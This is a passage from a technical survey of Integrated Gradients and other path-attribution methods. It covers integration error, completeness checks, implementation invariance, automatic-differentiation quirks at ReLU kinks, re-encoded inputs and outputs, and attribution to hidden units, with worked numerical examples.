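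The function $x_1x_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), shows how much the integration rule matters for a smooth model. The first feature's true attribution is 1/3. With four steps, the right-hand rule gives 0.469, the left-hand rule 0.219, the trapezoid rule 0.344 and the midpoint rule 0.328. Two Gauss–Legendre points give exactly 1/3. Going from four steps to eight roughly halves the right-hand rule's error, from 0.135 to 0.065, and cuts the midpoint rule's error to a quarter, from 0.0052 to 0.0013.

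For smooth models, the error is generally of order $1/m$ for the right-hand rule and $1/m^2$ for the midpoint rule, where $m$ is the number of steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) shows that the right-hand rule's error in the sum of the attributions is at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/(2m)$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the path. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides the behaviour of a simulated population among its agents, measured the midpoint rule's error against a known exact answer. The relative error fell from 0.004 at 5 points to 0.0000011 at 300. Sixty times as many points therefore cut the error by a factor of about 3,600, which matches the $1/m^2$ rate.

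One way to reduce integration error is to design the model to suit the integration rule. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, replaced the ReLUs in a network for graph data, such as molecules, with a function of the form x + cx². The slope along the path is then a polynomial of degree at most 15, so eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate it exactly, apart from rounding error. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary network's on all five test datasets. The guarantee covers only the model's raw scores, because converting them to probabilities is not a polynomial operation.

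Another approach keeps the simple sum but moves the points. Each left-hand step adds an error of approximately half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's width. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) places the points to minimise the sum of these errors, so the steps are shorter where the gradient changes quickly. Uneven spacing doesn't change the path, so the true integral stays the same.

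### What kinks do to the error

The bounds above assume that the gradient changes gradually, but in a ReLU network it jumps. For the one-unit network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope drops from 1 to 0 halfway along the path and the true attribution is 1. The rules give the following, with the usual software convention that the slope of a ReLU at exactly 0 is 0:

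| Rule | $m = 4$ | $m = 5$ | $m = 10$ | $m = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-hand | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Left-hand | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Trapezoid | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand rule is no more accurate with ten steps than with five, and with six it is worse, giving 0.67. When $m$ is even, one of its points lands on the kink, and the error is $2/m$ instead of $1/m$. The midpoint rule is off by 0.2 with five steps. It is exact with four, but only because the kink happens to lie in the middle of the path. If the input is 3 instead of 2, the true attribution is still 1, but the four-step midpoint rule gives 0.75.

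With kinks, the error of the equal-step rules still shrinks overall in proportion to $1/m$, but unevenly, and the midpoint and trapezoid rules lose their $1/m^2$ rate. The constant of proportionality also grows with the number and size of the jumps in the gradient, and a real network has many. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found every kink on the line from a black image to each test image for three networks that classify small photographs. The average number of linear pieces per line ranged from about 2,600 to 14,000 across the networks. Since the gradient is constant within a piece, one evaluation per piece gives the exact IG attribution.

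They used these exact values to test the approximations. The left-hand rule needed 137 to 269 points on average to come within 5% of the exact value, and the trapezoid rule needed 92 to 223, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. They recommend the trapezoid rule, although every network had some images on which it did worse than the simpler rules. As in the table, some accurate answers were luck. For some images, five points gave a very accurate answer while four or six gave a very poor one. They therefore counted a number of points as accurate only if the error stayed within 5% when they added up to five more.

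### The completeness gap

Most users don't have an exact answer to compare with, so they rely on the completeness check. The completeness gap is the difference between the computed sum and the true change in output:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big).$$

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the change in output between baseline and input, though they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network. A percentage tolerance makes little sense when the output barely changes, because even a tiny error is then a large percentage of the change.

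A large gap proves that something is wrong, but a small gap doesn't prove that the attributions are right, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 2, and each feature's true attribution is 1. Along the path, the slope for the first feature climbs from 0 to 2 while the slope for the second falls from 2 to 0. The right-hand rule with $m$ steps gives $1 + 1/m$ and $1 - 1/m$, which add up to exactly 2 for every $m$. With a single step, it gives (2, 0), and the left-hand rule gives (0, 2). Both pass the completeness test perfectly, yet one gives all the credit to the first feature and the other gives it all to the second.

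The completeness test fails here because it checks only the integral of the output's total slope along the path, whereas each feature has its own integral. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's three networks, the attributions were still off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average at step counts large enough to pass the test, which suggests that this matters in practice.

Some recent work therefore also checks the individual attributions. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, correlates the attributions from $m$ steps with those from $2m$. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) splits IG further, into contributions from each chain of neurons between input and output, and compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps. In a small digit classifier, the completeness gap was already below 1% at 8 steps,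 the fewest tested, but the list of strongest chains needed 64 steps to overlap by more than 90% with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images.

Doubling the number of steps would expose the error in the example above, where the attributions move from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). But a correlation ignores overall scale, so it can be perfect even if every attribution is half the size it should be. The completeness gap would catch that error. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows with controlled examples that a feature ranking can be stable even when the values are inaccurate. It makes sense to both double the steps and check the completeness gap.

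### Randomly sampled baselines

Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines, often examples from the training data, so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. Running a full integral for each baseline would be expensive. Instead, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, each of $m$ draws picks one random baseline $b^{(j)}$ and one random position $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1:

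$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(x_i - b_i^{(j)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b^{(j)} + \alpha_j(x - b^{(j)})\big).$$

The typical error of an average over $m$ random draws is of order $m^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose the one-unit network's baseline stays at 0 and only the position is random. Each draw then gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.1, five times the right-hand rule's error with 100 steps. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 draws. Explaining the same model twice also gives different attributions unless both runs use the same random numbers.

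Achara and colleagues applied Expected Gradients to language models that answer medical questions, to find which words made a model uncertain. They used 512 draws per question for SmolLM3-3B and three sets of 1,024 for Llama-2-7B. That is six times as many draws, but it reduces the random error only by a factor of about 2.4. To check completeness, they compared the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's uncertainty on the original question and its average uncertainty over the baselines.

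*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* shows that for one special family of baselines the randomness is unnecessary. The method draws its baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input, at a random fraction $s$ of the way along, and averages the IG attributions from all of them. A point at fraction $\alpha$ contributes only if the path starts before it, that is, if $s \le \alpha$. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability of this, the whole average collapses into one weighted integral:

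$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

For smooth models, a sum over $m$ equal steps approximates the integral with error of order $1/m$, compared with order $m^{-1/2}$ for $m$ random samples. In a test on a three-variable function, the sum's error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of random sampling for the same number of gradient evaluations.

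The result doesn't speed up Expected Gradients in general, because baselines from a training set don't lie on a single line through the input. The attributions also differ from IG's because they add up to the output at the input minus the *average* output along the path. For the one-unit network with uniform sampling, that sum is 0.25 instead of 1. The paper also proves that uniform sampling cuts the variance caused by noisy gradients to a third. But for a linear model it also halves the attributions, so the standard deviation of the noise is about 15% larger relative to their size.

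A method can also add random sampling to a deterministic rule. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which scores a language model's weights instead of its inputs, evaluates only a random selection of the points on a trapezoid grid. A finer grid reduces the discretization error, but only more draws reduce the sampling error.

The slope of a log-log plot of error against step count shows which rate applies. The slope is −1 for an error of order $1/m$ and −1/2 for one of order $m^{-1/2}$. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail et al., 2026) includes such a plot for a method that bends the path to follow known causes and effects among the features, so that a gene can get credit for its influence on other genes. The method has to estimate the direction of its path numerically as well as sum the gradients. On artificial data with 100 features, the completeness gap roughly halved each time the number of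 steps doubled, which is the $1/m$ rate.

At 100 steps the gap was about 0.2% of the output change, compared with 0.000006% for ordinary IG. This comparison favors IG because the model was a linear regression. Its slopes are constant, so IG needs only one step and its remaining gap is rounding error. The plot also shows only the total, not how quickly each gene's attribution settles.

### Step counts for large models

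Measurements from 2025 and 2026 don't support a single recommended number of steps. For the weather model in GNN-VIEW, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the output change, even on the 50 targets that the model predicted worst. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, four steps recovered 99.4% of the change in temperature and 98.8% in precipitation, and increasing to 64 steps only swapped two features in the ranking. The gap between the recovered and actual change still exceeded 5% on some targets, so the tool's developers suggest eight steps where the hardware allows.

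A vision transformer, an image classifier that splits a picture into patches, needed more steps. Liu and colleagues measured average gaps of 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.2% at 128, 256 and 512 steps for pictures of pill bottles. For pictures of convertibles, the gap was still 1.1% at 512 steps.

Language models can need even more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but Qwen2.5 converged more slowly, so the study used 1,000 steps for it. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a problem with the integral itself, which more steps cannot fix. When the baseline is all zeros, the gradients near it are so large that they dominate the integral, even though the inputs there are far from any text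 the model has seen.

Using too few steps can also change a study's conclusion. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) measured a difference in similarity between attributions inside a language model. The difference was 0.06 with one step, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with the seven used in the main analysis.

The number of steps needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. The million-agent study used 30 points because the integration error was then about a hundredth of the variation between random samples of agents. A comparison of two models needs a similar margin. Suppose one model returns $\min(x, 1)$ and the other returns $\min(x, 1.01)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, and for the input 2 their true attributions are 1 and 1.01. With four right-hand steps, the computed attributions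 are 0.5 and 1, because the point $x = 1$ is at the first model's kink but just before the second's. Almost all of this difference is integration error, and using 100 steps reduces the difference to 0.02.

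## Two implementations of the same function

The functions $\min(x, 1)$ and $\min(x, 1.01)$ have slightly different outputs, so their attributions should differ slightly. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for functionally equivalent models, whose outputs are the same for every input. Every path method with a fixed path meets this requirement if the gradients exist.

### The proof for fixed paths

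Suppose $f$ and $g$ are functionally equivalent. The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $x + he_i$ is the input $x$ with feature $i$ raised by $h$. The right-hand side contains nothing except outputs of $f$, and $g$ has the same outputs, so the two gradients are equal wherever they exist. The other factor in a path method, the speed at which each feature moves along the path, doesn't depend on the model at all. The two integrals therefore have the same integrand and the same value:

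$$A_i^{\gamma}(f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\,dt = A_i^{\gamma}(g).$$

The argument also applies to finite sums. If both computations use the same points and weights, they add up the same numbers, so the results match for every feature, even with a single step.

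Causal Integrated Gradients needs more than a shared baseline and shared points, because its formula includes a second model that predicts each feature from its causes. Michiels and colleagues therefore claim implementation invariance only under conditions on the causal graph and this second model. When a method uses the model's gradients to choose its path, the path will also be the same for $f$ and $g$ if their gradients match at every point where the method evaluates them.

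### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Some well-known attribution methods fail the test. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to value times weight. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but compares the network's state at the input with its state at the baseline. It replaces the slope of each unit with a discrete slope, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For each route from a feature to the output, it then multiplies together the discrete slopes, the connection weights and the change in the feature.

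Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two small networks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x_1, x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \\
g(x_1, x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ are functionally equivalent. They differ only in that $f$ subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and $g$ subtracts it before. When $x_1$ is at least 1, the order doesn't affect the result. When $x_1$ is below 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU differ, but neither is positive, so both networks return 0.

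For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output at the input is 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, both networks return 0 for the first half. In the second half, the slopes are 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. IG therefore attributes $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ to the first feature and $1 \times (-\tfrac12) = -0.5$ to the second in both networks.

Under DeepLIFT, the input to the outer unit of $f$ rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its discrete slope is 1/2. The inner units pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ through unchanged, so the attributions are again 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its discrete slope is 1. The input to the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3. The first feature gets $1 \times \tfrac23 \times 3 = 2$ and the second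 gets −1.

LRP gives the same two attributions by different arithmetic. In $f$, the outer unit receives 3 from the first feature and −1 from the second, a total of 2, so LRP divides the output of 1 in proportion, giving 3/2 and −1/2. In $g$, the unit receives 2 and −1, a total of 1, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

| Method | Attributions for $f$ | Attributions for $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
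| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

The attributions in every entry add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. The LRP row depends on how the rule treats constants such as the −1. It follows the version that Kindermans and colleagues give, in which constants receive no share. If constants do take a share, LRP gives the features (3, −1) in both networks and assigns the remaining −1 to the constant. That version is invariant here, but the features' attributions no longer add up to the output change.

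Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because discrete slopes don't obey the chain rule. But the rule holds exactly in a simple chain, where each quantity depends only on the one before, because the intermediate changes cancel. It can fail when features combine. In $f$, both features pass through the outer unit, whose discrete slope of 1/2 averages a flat stretch with a steep one. In $g$, the flat stretch belongs to the unit that handles $x_1$ alone, so it no longer reduces the size of the attribution to $x_2$.

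Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail more crudely. They send a signal backwards through the network and discard it at any ReLU where it is negative. In $f$, the signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so the second feature always gets zero, even though raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 when $x_1$ is 3 lowers the output from 2 to 0. The result also depends on how the programmer writes the network. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ for every $x_2$, but in the second form part of the signal bypasses the ReLU. At (3, 1), the second feature then gets a slope of −1 instead of 0.

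Kindermans and colleagues extend this warning to raw gradients, which they say can differ between networks with different weights even when the predictions are identical for every input. This is true if "identical predictions" means only that the networks predict the same class. If their scores are also identical for every input, their gradients must be too, by the proof above.

### Kinks and automatic differentiation

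The proof doesn't apply where the gradient doesn't exist, which can be along the whole path. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined for this path, but software still returns an answer.

Neural-network libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. This requires a slope for ReLU even at 0, where it is usually set to 0. Suppose a programmer writes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$. Since $x_1 = x_2$ everywhere on the path, the ReLU's input is always 0, so the first term contributes nothing to the gradient and the software returns the attributions (0, 1). If a colleague writes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$, the software returns (1, 0).

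Adding steps doesn't help, because every point on the path gives the same gradient. The completeness gap is zero for both programs.

Built-in functions also differ in how they divide the gradient between tied inputs. In the PyTorch library, torch.max splits it equally between two tied numbers, while Python's own max function sends all of it to the first, as a reply in the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* shows. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.amax*, torch.max doesn't split the gradient when it takes the maximum along one axis of a table. Max pooling, a common layer in image classifiers, also sends the whole gradient to a single element, according to *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*.

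| Program for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | Computed attributions |
| --- | --- |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ | (0, 1) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ | (1, 0) |
| torch.max over both numbers | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Python's max | (1, 0) |
| 10 times the first program minus 9 times the second | (−9, 10) |

The last row adapts a trick from *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (Kakade and Lee, 2018), which writes the identity function as $x$, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and as 10 times the first form minus 9 times the second. The true derivative is 1 everywhere, but at $x = 0$ TensorFlow and PyTorch both returned 1, 0 and 10 for the three forms.

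Choosing a different slope for ReLU at 0 would not fix this. A slope of 1/2 gives the right answer for all three programs, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is also the identity, and it needs a slope $s$ that satisfies $s^2 + s = 1$, or about 0.618. For convex operations, PyTorch sensibly uses the smallest permissible gradient. But it applies this rule to each operation separately, and two programs for the same function can consist of different operations.

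In the identity example the function has no kink at all. Only the program has one. So software can break implementation invariance even where IG is perfectly well defined. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_2 ,$$

which is a roundabout way of writing $x_1$. The correct attributions from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are (1, 0). Both ReLUs have slope 0 on the path, so the software returns (0, 1) and gives all the credit to a feature that has no effect on the output.

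Bolte and Pauwels (2020) write in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* that automatic differentiation "acts on programs not on functions". They prove that no nontrivial rule for assigning derivatives to functions can account for all of its results. But they also prove that the integral of the software's gradient along any straight segment equals the change in output, even when the segment runs along a kink. The usual proof of completeness, such as the one in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, doesn't cover that case.

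*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) explains why completeness holds even when the split between the features is wrong. It considers all the gradients that automatic differentiation software might return at each point, and shows that at almost every point along a path, curved or straight, they all imply the same rate of change in the direction of travel. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) extends this result to all continuous piecewise smooth functions. On the diagonal, both features move at the same speed, so the rate of change is the sum of the two slopes, which is 1 for (0, 1), (1, 0) and even (−9, 10). The gradients differ only in directions that lead off the path, and completeness does not depend on those directions, so checking it cannot expose the error.

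How often this happens depends on the data. Bolte and Pauwels conclude that the effect on training is negligible, because training from random weights avoids the bad points with probability one. Attribution is more likely to hit them, since people choose baselines and inputs that are far from random. A loan model might use the larger of two yes-no features, "has missed a payment" and "has defaulted". Both are 0 at the baseline, so for applicants with a 1 on both, the features stay tied along the whole path. An image model that takes a maximum over neighbouring pixels has the same problem with a white patch and a black baseline. Exact ties are much less likely with continuous measurements such as income.

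A path that only crosses a kink causes a smaller problem. The one-unit networks $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ compute the same function, but at $x = 1$ the software returns a slope of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With baseline 0, input 2 and four right-hand steps, one point falls exactly on the kink, and the attributions are 0.5 and 1. With five steps no point does, and both networks get 0.8. With 100 steps the attributions are 0.98 and 1, and the gap shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

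Kakade and Lee also propose a method for handling ties. If the library's operations meet a technical condition, the method picks a random direction and returns the gradient immediately beside the point in that direction, using at most six times the computation needed to evaluate the function. On the diagonal, this gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, whichever program computes the maximum. With a new random direction at each step, the attributions approach (0.5, 0.5) as the number of steps grows. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, also gives each feature one half.

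### Re-encoded inputs

The proof above doesn't cover two models that make the same predictions from differently recorded data, but IG has a separate guarantee for many such cases.

The model $F = 2x_1 + x_2$ has attributions (6, 1) at the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). If another dataset records the first feature as $z_1 = x_1 + 10$, the matching model is $2(z_1 - 10) + x_2$, the input is (13, 1), and the prediction is still 7. If the baseline shifts too, to (10, 0), the first feature still changes by 3 and the attributions remain (6, 1). If the baseline stays at (0, 0), the first feature changes by 13 and the attributions become (26, 1).

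The second result is calculated correctly, but its baseline describes a different case. A recorded value of 0 corresponds to $x_1 = -10$, where the model's output is −20, and 26 + 1 = 27 is the difference between 7 and −20. The same thing happens with temperature if an analyst uses a baseline of zero without thinking about units, since 0 °C is the freezing point of water but 0 °F is about −18 °C.

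Affine scale invariance covers a new zero point for each feature as well as a new unit, provided the baseline goes through the same conversion. IG satisfies it. Let $z_i = c_ix_i + d_i$, with $c_i$ not zero, and let $g(z) = f(x)$ be the converted model. A straight line in one encoding is a straight line in the other, and points at the same fraction of the way correspond. The slope with respect to $z_i$ is $1/c_i$ times the slope with respect to $x_i$, while the distance travelled is $c_i$ times as long, so

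$$(z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} = c_i(x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

at every point of the path.

The digit networks of Kindermans and colleagues fit this pattern. IG produced identical heat maps for the two networks when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in each dataset, but different heat maps when the baseline was all zeros. Pixels in the second encoding run from −1 (black) to 0 (white), so the all-zero baseline is a white image there and a black image in the first encoding.

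They then shifted the data by a picture of checkered boxes instead of a single number. Now even the darkest-pixel baseline failed, and the boxes appeared in the heat maps. That baseline is a uniform image, so it didn't take on the checkered pattern when the data did. The proof implies that adding the same picture to the baseline would have restored the original heat map. The simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input has no baseline to adjust. For that method, they constructed a shift from a hand-drawn cat so that the drawing would appear in the explanation of a digit.

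Kindermans and colleagues treat these results as a weakness of the methods and propose a further axiom, input invariance, which requires that transformations that don't affect the model's predictions don't affect the attributions either. For IG, the weakness lies in the rule for picking the baseline, because rules such as "use all zeros" and "use the darkest pixel" depend on the recorded numbers rather than on what they represent. Normalising the data first helps with a constant shift, as they suggest, but they point out that it doesn't protect against transformations in general.

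Affine scale invariance applies only when each new feature depends on a single old one. Suppose a model adds an applicant's secured debt of 3 to their unsecured debt of 1. With a baseline of no debt, IG attributes 3 to secured debt and 1 to unsecured debt. If the bank records total debt and secured debt instead, the applicant's data is (4, 3) and the equivalent model returns the first number. IG now attributes 4 to total debt and 0 to secured debt. The attribution for secured debt has fallen from 3 to 0, although the applicant, prediction and baseline are the same. The guarantee also doesn't cover curved conversions such as the square root, because they bend the path.

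### Re-encoded outputs

Changing how a model reports its output can also alter the attributions. Switching from log-odds to probabilities changes the total to divide among the features and often their shares of it. Suppose a model's log-odds are $x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$, for which IG gives each feature 1 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, and IG gives 0.16 to the first feature and 0.22 to the second. The slope of the probability is the slope of the log-odds multiplied by $p(1 - p)$, which is largest when $p$ is near 0.5. Since the path starts at $p = 0.5$, this gives more weight to its early part, where the second feature contributes most of the rise in log-odds.

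With several classes there is a more serious problem. A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every input, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain a factor of $e^{q(x)}$, which cancels. But IG is linear, so the attributions for each logit change by the attributions of $q$, and $q$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", although much of the research on heat maps relies on them.

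For example, let the logit for "cat" be $2x_1$ and the logit for "dog" be $x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG on the cat logit gives (2, 0). Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes this to (2, 5), so the second feature now ranks first. In both versions, the probability of "cat" is 0.73 and IG on that probability gives (0.46, −0.23). The second feature counts against "cat" because it raises the "dog" logit more than the "cat" logit, but neither set of logit attributions shows this.

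This could happen by accident as well as by design. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered an image classifier in this way and made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that attributes to regions of an inner layer. The heat maps based on logits shifted to the top left corner of the picture, while those based on probabilities stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas also note that the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not tend to remove the added function. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility that two training runs could therefore end with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

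Logit gradients usually highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling given this freedom. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that $e^{z_c}$ behaves like an estimate of how common an image is among pictures of class $c$. The added function $q$ would then describe how typical the image is overall, which doesn't affect the choice between classes. To test this, they trained a network on small photographs with an extra objective that brought the implied estimate closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more informative, although accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Making the estimate worse made the gradients less informative. This helps explain why ordinary networks give reasonable heat maps, but it doesn't make a logit's attributions unique.

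Explaining probabilities avoids the ambiguity but may not give the most useful heat maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods did better when they explained logits instead, and that researchers often don't clearly distinguish between the two. The difference between two logits is a reasonable compromise, because $q$ cancels and the result stays on the logit scale. For "cat" minus "dog", IG gives (2, −1) whether or not $q$ is added.

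## Hidden units in networks that compute the same function

Researchers also use path methods inside a network to find which parts produce an output. Equivalence is harder to judge there because two networks can compute the same function with different parts.

The method starts by splitting the network in two at a hidden layer. The first part, $H$, turns the input into hidden values, $h = H(x)$, one for each unit in that layer. The second part, $G$, turns those values into the output, so $f(x) = G(H(x))$. A path method can then treat the hidden values as the input to $G$, with $h' = H(x')$ as the baseline.

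### Layer IG and conductance

Layer IG moves the hidden values along a straight line from $h'$ to $h$:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h' + t(h - h')\big)\,dt .$$

Some of the points on this line may be combinations of hidden values that no input can produce. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, avoids this. It moves the *input* along a straight line, $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$, and follows the hidden values wherever they go:

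$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(H(\gamma(t))\big)\,\frac{d}{dt}H_j(\gamma(t))\,dt .$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues originally defined conductance by using the chain rule to divide each input feature's IG attribution among the hidden units, then adding up each unit's shares. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that this sum equals the formula above, so conductance is a path method on the hidden layer, usually with a curved path. To compute it, software multiplies the slope at each step by the change in the unit's value during that step, then adds up the products.

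Both methods satisfy completeness, but they can divide the total differently. Suppose a network with one input computes $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$ and multiplies them, and the input moves from 0 to 1. Layer IG gives each unit 1/2. Conductance follows the path the hidden values take, which is the curve $h_2 = h_1^2$, and gives 1/3 to the first unit and 2/3 to the second.

If a programmer rewrites $G$ or $H$ so that each still computes the same function, neither method's attributions change, for the same reason as with input features. Problems arise when rebuilding the network changes the hidden values.

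### Rescaling, renumbering and copying units

For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. For example, the one-unit network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - 10x)/10$. As the input goes from 0 to 2, the hidden value falls by 1 in the original network and by 10 in the rescaled one, but the output's slope with respect to the unit is −1 in the original and −0.1 in the rescaled one. Layer IG and conductance both multiply slope by change, so they give the unit an attribution of 1 in either network. Renumbering the units doesn't affect their attributions either, because each unit keeps its attribution under its new number.

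Methods that use only the slope fail this test. Internal influence, for example, averages the slope along the path without multiplying by the change, and gives −1 for the first version and −0.1 for the second. In an experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues on 100 photographs, switching off the ten filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across the image) with the highest internal influence changed the network's prediction for only five photographs. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, switching off an average of 3.7 was enough to change the prediction.

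Gradients with respect to a network's weights have the same weakness. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which words it draws information from. A head multiplies a "query" by a "key", so doubling one and halving the other changes the gradients but not what the head does. Kim proves that suitable rescalings can put the heads in any order of importance. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was only one in three. In one sentiment classifier, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from two versions that had made identical predictions. One version kept an accuracy of 94.84%, while the other fell to 50.92%, about the level of guessing. Engineers routinely do such rescalings when they compress models, so this could happen unintentionally.

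Conductance stays the same even when a unit is rescaled nonlinearly. In the example above, the second unit could compute $x$ instead of $x^2$, with the second part of the network doing the squaring, $G = h_1h_2^2$. Conductance still gives 1/3 and 2/3, because the slope of the output with respect to the unit and the unit's rate of change along the path change by reciprocal factors at every point. Layer IG changes from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3), just as ordinary IG changes when an analyst records an input as its square root.

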